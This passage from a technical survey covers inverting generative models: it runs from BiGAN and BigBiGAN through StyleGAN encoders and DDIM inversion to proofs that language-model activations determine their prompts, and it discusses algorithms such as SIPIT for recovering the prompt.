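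In another experiment, the "code" was an image, and the models had to match cars photographed from 11 angles. BiGAN's pairing changed considerably during training, which the theory allows. Training with the correct partner for 1% of the images gave much higher accuracy than training with none.

Rubenstein and colleagues also found that a reconstruction loss could improve BiGAN, but only if they used it to train the encoder and not the generator. Otherwise the generated images became blurred or faded. The improvement required careful tuning of the loss's weight, and many runs did little better than untrained networks.

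The choice of images for the reconstruction loss matters too. When Rubenstein and colleagues trained an encoder to reconstruct real photographs through a fixed generator, it mapped some photographs that the generator could not produce to codes far outside the prior, and the reconstructions were faded and blurry. They avoided this by training the encoder to reconstruct generated images instead, but then the encoder, like a latent regressor, had no training on photographs.

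### BigBiGAN

Donahue and Simonyan (2019) ran the largest test of joint matching in *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*. Their model, BigBiGAN, replaced BiGAN's generator with that of BigGAN, one of the best image generators of the time, and used a much more powerful encoder. They also changed the discriminator to give separate scores to the image, the code and the pair. The image score gives the generator a direct signal about whether its images look real, although in theory the extra scores are redundant because matching the pairs already matches the images and the codes.

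They tested the encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its features to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table shows how some of their changes affected the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images held out from the training set, and the generator's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower for better generators.

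| Version | Accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Basic BigBiGAN | 48.10 | 31.19 |
| Pair score only, as in BiGAN | 46.71 | 42.92 |
| Deterministic encoder | 46.97 | 31.31 |
| Generator with a third of the capacity | 43.59 | 247.30 |
| Encoder with larger input images | 50.80 | 27.86 |
| Larger inputs and a much wider encoder | 57.15 | 28.15 |
| The same, with faster learning for the encoder | 60.15 | 28.54 |

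The extra scores mainly improved the generated images. An ordinary BigGAN without an encoder had an FID of 30.91, so adding an encoder in the basic BigBiGAN barely reduced image quality, whereas adding one with the original objective made the images much worse. A weak generator reduced accuracy, which supports the idea that an encoder learns more from a better generator. But the largest gains came from making the encoder bigger and training it faster.

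On the official test images, the best model reached 60.8%, or 61.3% with a different transformation of the same features. The original BiGAN had reached 31.0%, but with a much older encoder design. A fairer comparison is a network with the same design as the best model's encoder, trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. It reached 55.4%. A method that learned to predict one part of an image from other parts reached 61.0% without a generator, so Donahue and Simonyan could reasonably claim to match the state of the art.

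These percentages do not measure how well the encoder recovers the code, because the classifier used features from the encoder's convolutional part. Four more layers separated those features from the 120-number code.

The reconstructions are more direct evidence. Given a photograph of a dog, BigBiGAN often generated a different dog of a similar breed, facing the same way. Donahue and Simonyan call the results far from pixel-perfect and take them as a sign that the encoder captures high-level content more than low-level detail. They had hoped for this, because a neural network discriminator may penalise a change of subject more than a change of pixels.

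The encoder failed by the theorem's standard, because its code generates a different dog from the one in the photograph. This failure may matter less for interpretability. A researcher could still use the code to study how the generator represents breed or pose, but not to explain a particular dog's markings, which the code doesn't reproduce.

### Joint matching in 2025 and 2026

Joint matching is now mostly of historical interest for large image models. The 2025 survey *Generative AI in Depth* lists ALI as one of two families of hybrid between adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, and describes diffusion models as the leaders on large datasets. Many diffusion models work on codes from an encoder, but that encoder usually comes from an autoencoder trained with an explicit reconstruction loss, which BiGAN and ALI left out.

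Researchers largely turned to self-supervised methods to learn useful image features. These methods train a network on a task such as predicting a missing part of an image, and they don't need a generator. Some smaller models still use joint matching, including the 2025 model of human perception mentioned earlier. To find codes for a large generator, researchers now usually train the generator first and then invert it.

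## Can large image generators be inverted after training?

Inverting a trained generator means searching, without changing its weights, for a code from which it reproduces a given image. Adding an encoder therefore can't make the generator's images worse, as joint training sometimes did, but the generator also can't adapt to the encoder. Researchers can test an inversion method by running the generator on the inferred code and comparing the output with the original, which works for any photograph. They can also sample a code, generate an image from it, and check whether the method recovers that code, which works only for generated images. A method can reproduce an image well but recover its code poorly, which matters because explaining how the generator made the image requires the right code.

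### Searching, predicting, and doing both

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, a survey, divide the methods into three kinds. Some search for the code separately for each image, some train an encoder to predict it, and hybrids predict a code and then refine it. All of them are trying to solve

z* = argmin ℓ( G(z), x ), over all codes z

where ℓ measures the difference between two images, for example by squared pixel error.

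*Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2016) presents an early, four-step version of the search.

1. Draw a starting code from the prior.
2. Run the generator and measure how far its output is from the target image.
3. Backpropagate through the frozen generator to find how each number in the code affects the error, and change the code slightly to reduce it.
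4. Repeat the last two steps until the code settles.

The search needs no encoder or training data. However, it starts from scratch for every image and can get stuck at a code that is better than nearby codes but not the best overall.

Creswell and Bharath inverted a generator of handwritten digits whose prior was uniform over a fixed range. The average pixel error was 0.027, and it rose to 0.032 when they forced the code to stay inside that range. They saw this as a benefit because it suggests that the search can ignore the prior. This is a drawback for interpretability, though, because the search may return a code that the generator never received in training. Another of their generators, trained on characters from 30 writing systems, could reproduce most test characters from 20 others. So finding a code for an image doesn't show that the generator would be likely to produce that image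 on its own.

Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder using only generated images in *Invert and Defend*. They penalised it for predicting a code that differed from the sampled one, for reconstructions that differed from the original by more than a set tolerance, and for reconstructions that a discriminator could tell from ordinary outputs. A search could then start from the encoder's code. They compared these options on test photographs from CIFAR-10, and used a pretrained classifier to check whether each reconstruction showed the right kind of object.

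| Method | Squared pixel error | Reconstructions classified correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALI, trained jointly | 0.32 | 35% | 57.79 |
| Search alone, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% | 40.18 |
| Encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% | 22.35 |
| Encoder, then 200 search steps | 0.08 | 59% | 23.91 |

The search had the smallest pixel error, but its reconstructions lost the object more often than the encoder's did, because a blurry image can still have low pixel error. Refining the encoder's code reduced pixel error slightly but did not improve the classifier results.

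Like Rubenstein and colleagues, Lin and colleagues trained only on generated images to avoid blurry reconstructions of photographs that the generator can't produce. Lin and colleagues also prove that an encoder will recover nearly all codes from the prior if it recovers the codes of its training images to within a small error and the encoder and generator together are smooth enough. These assumptions exclude the hard case, where the generator gives the same image for two distant codes and no encoder can be close to both.

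### When an image has only one code

*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (Aberdam, Simon and Elad, 2020) gives conditions under which a generated image has a unique code, regardless of the method used to search for it. Each hidden layer of the generator multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer uses an invertible function instead.

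A unit is active if its output is above zero. The output of each active unit gives an exact equation for the layer before it. For an inactive unit, we know only that its input was not positive. If a code has 100 numbers and only 60 units in the next layer are active, there are 60 equations for 100 unknowns, so many codes generally fit. The hidden layer after the code therefore needs at least as many active units as the code has numbers.

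In later layers most of the unknowns are zero, but we don't know which ones. Suppose two different candidates for a layer each have s active units and both fit the layer above. Their difference has at most 2s nonzero entries, and the weight matrix must map it to zero. This requires some set of at most 2s columns to be linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them cancels out. The smallest number of linearly dependent columns is called the spark of the matrix. So if a candidate that fits has fewer active units than half the spark, no other candidate that fits has as few active units.

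If the weights are random numbers, a matrix with r rows and more columns than rows has a spark of r + 1, and only the rows belonging to active units count. The conditions then become

s₁ ≥ n₀, 2sᵢ ≤ sᵢ₊₁, and 2s_L ≤ n

where n₀ is the length of the code, sᵢ the number of active units in hidden layer i, L the number of hidden layers, and n the number of pixels. The number of active units has to at least double from each layer to the next. A code of 100 numbers could feed a layer with 100 active units, then one with 200, then an image of 400 pixels.

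For trained weights, the theorem uses the worst spark over all sets of active units of the given size. A large layer has far too many of these sets to check directly. The guarantee also covers only codes that satisfy the same sparsity conditions, so it doesn't rule out another code that activates more units.

Aberdam and colleagues tested the conditions on random generators with one hidden layer and a 625-pixel image. About half the hidden units were active, so a code of 100 numbers should need at least 200 hidden units, and a code of 200 should need 400. Every method failed below those widths. Two algorithms that work backwards one layer at a time recovered the codes perfectly above them, until the hidden layer became much larger than the image. Gradient descent still succeeded there because it searches only over the short code and doesn't have to solve for the wide layer separately. A layer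 of 1,000 units with 500 active breaks the doubling rule for a 625-pixel image, so the rule is sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

They also trained a generator of handwritten digits with layers of 20, 128, 392 and 784 numbers. On 512 generated digits, gradient descent often failed badly, and sometimes didn't even reproduce the image. Their layer-by-layer algorithm took about 75 seconds for the whole set, compared with 30 for gradient descent, but did nearly as well as an "oracle" that already had the list of active units. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a generator can't be inverted.

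The theory covers plain, fully connected networks. Large image generators use convolutions, rescale their activations and often add random noise inside the network, and nobody has shown that they meet the theory's conditions. The theorem also assumes that the generator made the image, so it does not cover photographs.

### Photographs that the generator cannot make

Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, tested this on StyleGAN, an adversarial generator that produces faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Their copy was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-quality pictures derived from CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity photographs. They trained an encoder for this generator and tried it on generated faces and on a set of unusual faces from CelebA.

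The average squared error was 0.026 on generated faces and 0.251 on the unusual ones. The reconstructions kept the background, pose and lighting but changed other features of the face, making it look more conventional than the original. To check whether the encoder caused the errors, Asperti and Tonelli also searched for the codes by gradient descent. This search reconstructed generated faces almost perfectly but also failed on the unusual ones. They conclude that these faces lie outside what StyleGAN can produce, and call its space of codes "not a space for minorities".

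A search can't prove that no code exists, but that is the most likely explanation, because the search succeeds on generated faces. Some of the error may arise because the two collections crop their pictures differently.

### A larger code for StyleGAN

StyleGAN's design offers a way around the problem. A small mapping network first turns the random code z into a "style" vector w of 512 numbers. The generator then feeds a copy of w into each of its layers (18 in the full-resolution model). The generator also works if the layers receive different vectors, so an inversion method can supply 18 separate ones, or 9,216 numbers in all. It can also use vectors that the mapping network would never produce. Researchers call the original space of style vectors W and the enlarged one W+.

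In the toy generator of faces, suppose one layer draws the head, another draws the hair, and both receive the same number for pose. The hair then always turns with the head. If the two layers can receive different numbers, the generator can match a photograph of someone whose hair is blowing sideways. But if a researcher then tries to turn the head, the hair may not follow properly, because the generator never trained with different pose numbers in the two layers.

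*Encoding in Style* (Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues, 2020) introduced pSp, an encoder that predicts all 18 vectors. It predicts the vectors for coarse features, such as pose, from a small, blurred summary of the image, and those for fine detail from a sharper one. Its loss combines pixel error, a perceptual distance (LPIPS, which compares a pretrained network's activations), a penalty for distance from the average style vector, and a face-recognition loss that penalises changes of identity. The table gives pSp's results on celebrity faces, with identity measured by a different recognition network from the one used in training.

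| Method | Identity similarity | LPIPS | Squared pixel error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by gradient descent | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 182.1 |
| Encoder, one vector | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.064 |
| Simple encoder, 18 vectors | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| pSp | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.105 |
| pSp without the identity loss | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.105 |

The larger code helped, but the search still gave the most faithful copies, though it took about 1,700 times as long as pSp. Adding the identity loss nearly tripled the similarity score without changing LPIPS or the pixel error, so a reconstruction can score well on the usual measures and still show a different person. Creswell and Bharath advised against using other pretrained networks in the loss when the aim is to understand the generator. An encoder trained with a face recogniser may favour codes that preserve what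 the recogniser responds to.

*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) showed the drawbacks of the larger code. Its encoder, e4e, predicts one style vector and a small offset from it for each remaining layer. Training starts with every offset fixed at zero, then lets the encoder learn them one at a time, with a penalty on their size. A discriminator also compares each predicted vector with real outputs of the mapping network. Both measures keep the code close to W, the space StyleGAN was trained with.

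In one test, pSp and e4e each encoded faces generated from 5,000 style vectors drawn from the mapping network. The average distance between the estimated code and the true code was 364.51 for pSp and 57.67 for e4e. On cars, the distances were 316.14 for an encoder much like pSp and 39.85 for e4e. pSp's face codes were thus more than six times as far from the true ones as e4e's, even though pSp reconstructed photographs of faces more accurately, with a squared error of 0.03 against 0.05. The test favours e4e somewhat, because the true code repeats one vector in every layer and e4e's training pushes it towards doing the same.

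The difference appears when someone edits the latent code. Tov and colleagues showed 87 people two images, one made with e4e and the other with pSp or its equivalent, and asked which looked more realistic.

| Images | Preferred e4e, reconstruction | Preferred e4e, after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56% | 86% |
| Cars | 74% | 82% |
| Horses | 94% | 87% |

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for these judgements. FID, for instance, rated the edited faces from pSp as better.

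"Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation" also reports a test that needs no human judges. The test encodes a photograph, edits the code and generates an image from it. It then encodes that image, reverses the edit and measures the distance between the result and the original code. A perfect inverse would give a distance of zero. For faces, the average was 54.67 with pSp and 22.32 with e4e. The test is useful for interpretability because it works on real photographs, whose true codes are unknown. But it can miss some mistakes because it never compares the photograph with its reconstruction. An encoder that gave the photograph the code of a different face would still pass if it recovered the codes of generated images correctly.

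*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) aims for both accurate reconstruction and good editing. It starts from a code in W and then slightly alters the generator to fit the photograph, as *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) points out. This is sensible for photo editing but awkward as an explanation, because the code now describes how a modified generator makes a photograph that the original generator may have been unable to make.

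### Running a diffusion model backwards

In a diffusion model, the starting noise serves as the latent code, and it has as many numbers as the image the model is denoising. The usual sampling method, DDPM, also adds fresh random noise at each denoising step. DDIM is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image completely.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) explains why DDIM can run in either direction. Its steps approximate a smooth path given by a differential equation, and following the equation backwards leads from the image to the noise. Under standard smoothness conditions, different paths never meet, so with infinitely small steps each image would have exactly one starting noise as its code.

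Real samplers take a limited number of steps, and this is where error enters. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one denoising step as

x_{t−1} = m x_t + n ε(x_t)

where x_t is the noisier image, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and m and n are known constants for that step. Solving for the noisier image gives

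x_t = ( x_{t−1} − n ε(x_t) ) / m

The right-hand side still contains the unknown x_t, as an input to the network. Standard DDIM inversion replaces this input with x_{t−1}, which is already known, assuming that neighbouring images are nearly the same.

Suppose that an image is a single number, m is 1, n is −0.1 and ε(x) is x². Starting from 2, a step gives 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Inverting 1.6 by the standard method gives 1.6 + 0.1 × 1.6² = 1.856, which is 0.144 below the true answer. Putting 1.856 into the network in place of 1.6 gives 1.6 + 0.1 × 1.856² ≈ 1.944. Repeating this substitution, which is called fixed-point iteration, gives 1.978 and then values that approach 2. If n is −0.01, the step from 2 gives 1.96 and the standard method's error is only 0.0016.

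In the same example, the wrong code can give a perfect reconstruction. A step starting from 8 gives 8 − 0.1 × 64 = 1.6, exactly as a step from 2 does. With n at −0.01, the other starting value that gives the same result as 2 is 98. Large steps can therefore take two codes to the same output even when the smooth path would keep them distinct. Zeng and colleagues do not establish whether the steps of real models are injective.

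They tested inversion with 50 steps on models of faces, bedrooms and churches, using generated images whose starting noise they knew. The noise has a variance of 1, so guessing zero for every pixel would give an average squared error of about 1. They tried two fixed-point methods, AIDI and another that gave nearly the same errors. Their own hybrid uses gradient descent, with 1,000 updates, for the reverse step nearest the image and fixed-point iteration for the rest.

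| Method | Noise error, faces | Noise error, bedrooms | Noise error, churches | Image error, faces | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.795 | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.029 | 1.5 |
| AIDI | 0.879 | 0.151 | 0.380 | 0.00002 | 15 |
| Hybrid | 0.239 | 0.092 | 0.244 | 0.00002 | 76 |

AIDI reconstructed images of faces almost perfectly, but the noise it inferred was hardly closer to the true noise than a blank answer would be. The inferred noise showed the outline of the person's head, which random noise would not. AIDI did much better on bedrooms and churches, so the failure varies between models.

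Zeng and colleagues also generated faces from the point halfway between the true noise and the inferred noise. If the two are nearly the same, the midpoint should give the same face. The image error was 0.139 for the hybrid, 0.450 for DDIM inversion and 1.304 for AIDI. AIDI's midpoints often gave corrupted images, so its inferred noise was not close to the true noise, even though it reproduced the right face.

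The largest errors occur in the reverse steps closest to the finished image, even with 1,000 steps. The hybrid's gradient descent works well on the step next to the finished image and badly on all the others. Zeng and colleagues suspect that noise in the later targets makes the optimisation harder, but they have no proof.

These methods all reuse the generator's own network instead of training an encoder to predict the noise, so they must repeat the computation for every image. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the iterations. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses only 20 steps of DDIM inversion, which introduces some error and visibly smooths the reconstructed images.

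DDPM samples randomly, so the image depends on the starting noise and on every later random draw. Zeng and colleagues point out that the image doesn't uniquely determine these. The sampler is still approximately reversible in Taylor and colleagues' sense. A diffusion model learns to undo a process that gradually adds noise to images, so running that process on a photograph gives a plausible series of intermediate images. From these we can calculate the random draws that would have produced the photograph.

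This inference takes little compute, but the starting noise it returns contains almost no information about the picture. Adding noise to the same photograph twice gives two nearly unrelated starting points. Most of the information is in the later draws, so a researcher would have to interpret the whole series to explain the image.

### Which failures proved serious

In the tests on StyleGAN and DDIM, even the slow methods needed only one to three minutes per image, so computational hardness is a poor explanation for the errors that researchers found in these models. The tests don't answer Taylor and colleagues' general objection that an inverse could take too long to compute, because there is no obvious reason why a face generator would compute anything like a product of secret primes.

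StyleGAN had a serious problem with images it could not generate. Enlarging its latent code makes reconstructions more accurate, but mostly by using the generator in ways it was not trained for. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the original generator could have produced the photograph.

For interpretability, the worst failure is a wrong code that reproduces the right image, because the usual test can't detect it. This happened with both StyleGAN and DDIM, and in each case a method designed to avoid it reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Researchers can't measure how much error remains on real photographs. The DDIM results come from fairly simple models. Most text-to-image systems denoise a compressed version of the image and also take a text prompt as input, and Zeng and colleagues caution that the methods they compared may behave differently on these systems.

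## Is there a latent code to infer in a language model?

An image generator starts from a code that determines the whole image. An ordinary language model doesn't start from a code that fixes the topic, tone or ending of its text. It reads the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Before training an encoder, we have to decide what it should infer. It could be the random numbers used to pick the tokens, the input text that produced an activation, or a hidden variable such as a strategy, which we would have to add to the model.

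### The random numbers that pick the words

A program usually generates text either by sampling from the model's probabilities or by always taking the most probable token, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fish". To sample, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "cat" if it is below 0.6, "dog" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "fish" if it is higher. If we see "dog", the exact posterior for that number is uniform between 0.6 and 0.9, and we can find it without any training.

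The random numbers for a whole text fit the definition of a latent code. They are independent under the prior, and together with the prompt they determine the text. Anyone who has the model and the text can work out the range each number fell in, so the computation is reversible in Taylor and colleagues' sense.

However, the ranges reveal no concepts. "Dog" corresponds to 0.6–0.9 only because we listed "cat" first. If we list "fish" first and "cat" last, "dog" corresponds to 0.1–0.4, but the model produces the same distribution of text. A value of 0.7 may also give "dog" at one position and a comma at the next. Given the model and the prompt, the ranges are just another way of writing down the text. If the program always picks the most probable token, there are no random numbers to infer.

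A single random draw can still have a large effect on the text. If a model has written "We prove this by" and gives "induction" and "contradiction" equal probability, one random number determines which method the proof uses. But the next word already shows us the method, so inferring the number would tell us nothing more about it.

### Why different prompts give different activations

The text a language model has read causes its activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) ask whether an activation also determines that text. They study decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, where the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. They prove that, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same activation at the last token after the final layer.

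The theorem concerns only the vectors that prompts actually produce, so it can hold even though some parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, shifts and rescales a vector, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) both become (−1, 1). But the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts, and a continuous space of activations has room for each to produce a different vector.

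A toy model with a single weight θ shows how the proof works. Suppose it turns prompt A into the number θ and prompt B into θ². These outputs are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being either. In the real proof, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of all the model's weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing, for any two different prompts, a setting of the weights that gives them different activations. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair has the same activations is also zero.

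The proof fails without this smoothness. If the toy model used ReLU and gave max(0, θ) for A and max(0, 2θ) for B, both outputs would be zero whenever θ was negative, which is half the time. Nikolaou and colleagues check that the activation functions of modern language models are analytic.

The argument so far covers a model with random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to trained models by showing that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume onto the thin set where prompts collide. The result holds after any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. A person could still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input).

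*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer, provided that for each pair of prompts, some setting of the weights gives them different representations. It also requires smooth training updates. Gradient clipping and low-precision weight updates, both common, break this condition, so the theorem may not strictly apply to a model trained in the usual way.

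Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two activations as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The smallest distance for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Distances were also larger in the later layers of other models, but von Strauss finds that this happens mainly because the activations get longer.

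In a harder test, they added each token in the vocabulary in turn to the ten prompts with the closest activations. For Gemma3-1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The tests suggest that frequent collisions are unlikely, but they can't show that there are none because they cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

### Recovering the prompt token by token

Knowing that only one prompt produces a given activation doesn't tell us how to find that prompt. For example, a generator that multiplies two large secret primes is injective, but recovering the primes from their product is hard. Nikolaou and colleagues offer an algorithm called SIPIT for recovering the prompt, which requires the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position of the prompt.

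1. Try different tokens in the first position and run the model on each, until one gives the observed activation at that position.
2. Keep that token, and try different tokens in the second position until the activation there matches too.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

SIPIT can recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time because later tokens don't affect earlier activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

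SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of GPT-2 Small. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. On average, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary for each token.

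*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a variant that searches over continuous vectors instead of tokens. At each position, it adjusts a vector until the model's activation is close to the observed one. It then looks for real tokens with nearby embeddings and checks each candidate by running the model on it. With GPT-2 Small and 10-token prompts, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps raised this to about 84%, and checking up to 10,000 candidates instead of 2,000 raised it to 97.5%. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the continuous search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

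Most errors were on common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector gives the wrong token. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the method recovered these tokens more reliably.

Their method also detects its own mistakes. Running the model on a correct token reproduces the observed activation almost exactly, while a wrong token leaves an error that grows over the rest of the prompt. By the end, the total errors of correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. If the activations match at every position, injectivity implies that the prompt is right. The image generators of the previous section allowed no such check, because a wrong code could reproduce the right image.

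### Rounding, and what "invertible" means

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. If a computer keeps only one decimal place, activations of 0.12 and 0.14 both become 0.1. Von Strauss looked for such collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found none at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers. This is consistent with SIPIT's success on 4-bit models, where the weights were rounded and the activations could still take many different values.

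A more serious objection is that the inverse may be hard to find. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, separates three meanings of "invertible". The strictest requires the model's function to be one-to-one and to reach every possible output. Language models fail this test because some of their operations map different vectors to the same one. A second definition requires only that no two inputs in a given finite set share an output, and nearly every model meets it. Badger prefers a third, practical definition, which requires that someone can find and run the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing.

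To test this, Badger froze several language models and trained a decoder for each to reconstruct the whole input from the last token's activation alone. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this activation identifies the prompt, but they left an efficient method for recovering it to future work. The table shows the percentage of tokens that Badger's decoders got right.

| Frozen model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
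|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

With 512 tokens, decoders recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a small transformer that Badger trained to predict text, barely more than the 4.7% from an untrained one. A decoder could probably reach that level by guessing common words. A new decoder recovered 33.5% when the frozen transformer had been trained to reproduce its input, so the low scores were not simply due to weak decoders.

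Badger concludes that the activations of ordinary language models contain little information about the input. They contain all of it in the sense of Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, because even a tiny difference between two activations is enough to tell two prompts apart. Both results can hold if most of the input survives only as differences too fine for a decoder to learn to use. Information that a decoder can learn to use matters more for an encoder. SIPIT succeeds because it has an activation for every token and can recover the tokens one at a time.

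### Recovering the prompt from the model's output

Users of a language model normally can't see its activations, but they may see some of its next-token probabilities. These can reveal the final activation h almost directly. The model multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for each token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If wᵢ is the row of the matrix for token i, then for any two tokens

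log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

In the earlier example, log(0.6/0.1) is 1.79 and log(0.3/0.1) is 1.10. If h had only two numbers, these two equations would usually determine it. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so determining it takes thousands of equations, but the vocabulary is large enough to provide them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the injectivity theorem extends to these probabilities, with the same caveats about precision. In principle, then, the full list of probabilities for a single next token identifies the whole prompt.

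In practice, recovery is far from perfect. Nazir and colleagues train an encoder to recover prompts from the probabilities that the target model computes while replying. Without the matrix they can't solve for h, but they can compute a linear transformation of it, which works equally well as the encoder's input. For Llama 2 Chat, the encoder recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly from one step of the reply and 51.1% from 64 steps. Later steps help because a model may not use some part of the prompt until well into its reply.

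This encoder resembles a latent regressor because it trains only on prompts from one collection and their outputs. Its results depend on the kind of prompt. The version that recovered 51.1% of held-out prompts from that collection recovered 60.5% of coding requests from another collection, but only 13.0% of prompts from a set of conversations about helpful and harmful requests.

More than one prompt may fit a given reply. *PTP (2026)* describes the relation as many-to-many, because sampling can give different replies to the same prompt and the same reply to different prompts. It trains an inverse language model, which predicts previous tokens instead of next ones, on text the target model generated. Sampling from the inverse model gives several candidate prompts, all of which lead the target model to similar replies. This procedure is closer to inferring a posterior over prompts than to finding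 a single answer. More evidence narrows the set of candidates. As *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out, someone trying to discover a chatbot's hidden instructions can collect many replies to different questions.

### Containing information and using it

These results are important for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing a model's activations in effect stores the user's text. The results matter less for interpretability, because a researcher studying a model usually has the prompt already.

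Suppose a model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". SIPIT can recover all five input words from the activations, but we can't tell from this whether the model produced "are" because "keys" is plural, because similar phrases appeared in its training data, or for some other reason. To find out, we would have to change parts of the input or the activations and see how the output changes.

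Recovering the code reveals little about how the model uses it, because the theorem applies even to a transformer with random weights, before any training. Such a model's activations identify the prompt just as surely as a trained model's do, although it has learned nothing about language. The recovered code therefore can't explain what training added.

Nikolaou and colleagues nonetheless see injectivity as a sound foundation for interpretability. Researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the prompt from an activation. If a probe fails, the theorem implies that the information was present but in a form the probe couldn't use. Injectivity also makes a probe's success less informative. The activation determines the prompt and therefore every property of it, so a powerful enough probe could in principle predict any of them. Success is more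 informative when the probe is very simple, because it shows that the property is easy to read off the activation.

### Adding a variable for the strategy

A hidden variable can also be something that we introduce to explain variation in a model's answers. Altabaa and Lafferty do this for the strategies that a language model uses to solve problems. Their aim is to split the distribution p(y|x) of responses y to a problem x into two parts:

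p(y|x) ≈ ∫ r(z|x) g(y|x, z) dz

The router r takes a problem x and outputs a distribution over strategies z. Each z is a list of numbers, which the generator g receives as an extra token, along with the problem, before it writes a response y. During training, an encoder q(z|x, y) infers z from the problem and the finished response. The router, generator and encoder all start as copies of the original language model with small additions.

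The usual way to train such a model is to maximize the variational lower bound, with the router in place of the prior. Suppose a model solves 3x + 6 = 21 by subtracting 6 first in half of its responses and dividing by 3 first in the other half, and that choice determines the rest of the response. As in the coin example for variational autoencoders, an empty code and an informative one then have the same total loss of 0.693, which is all prediction loss for the empty code and all divergence for the informative one. The problem is worse here than in an ordinary variational autoencoder because the pretrained generator already produces the right responses without z, so training starts close to a solution that ignores z.

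Altabaa and Lafferty change the objective to

loss = R + β KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ r(z|x) )

where R is the prediction loss as a fraction of the original model's loss. In the example, R is 1 if the generator ignores z and 0 if z specifies the strategy. With β set to 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.07, so training now favours the informative code. R can also give more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict. The idea is that these are often the points where a response commits to one strategy, while later tokens mostly follow from the choice.

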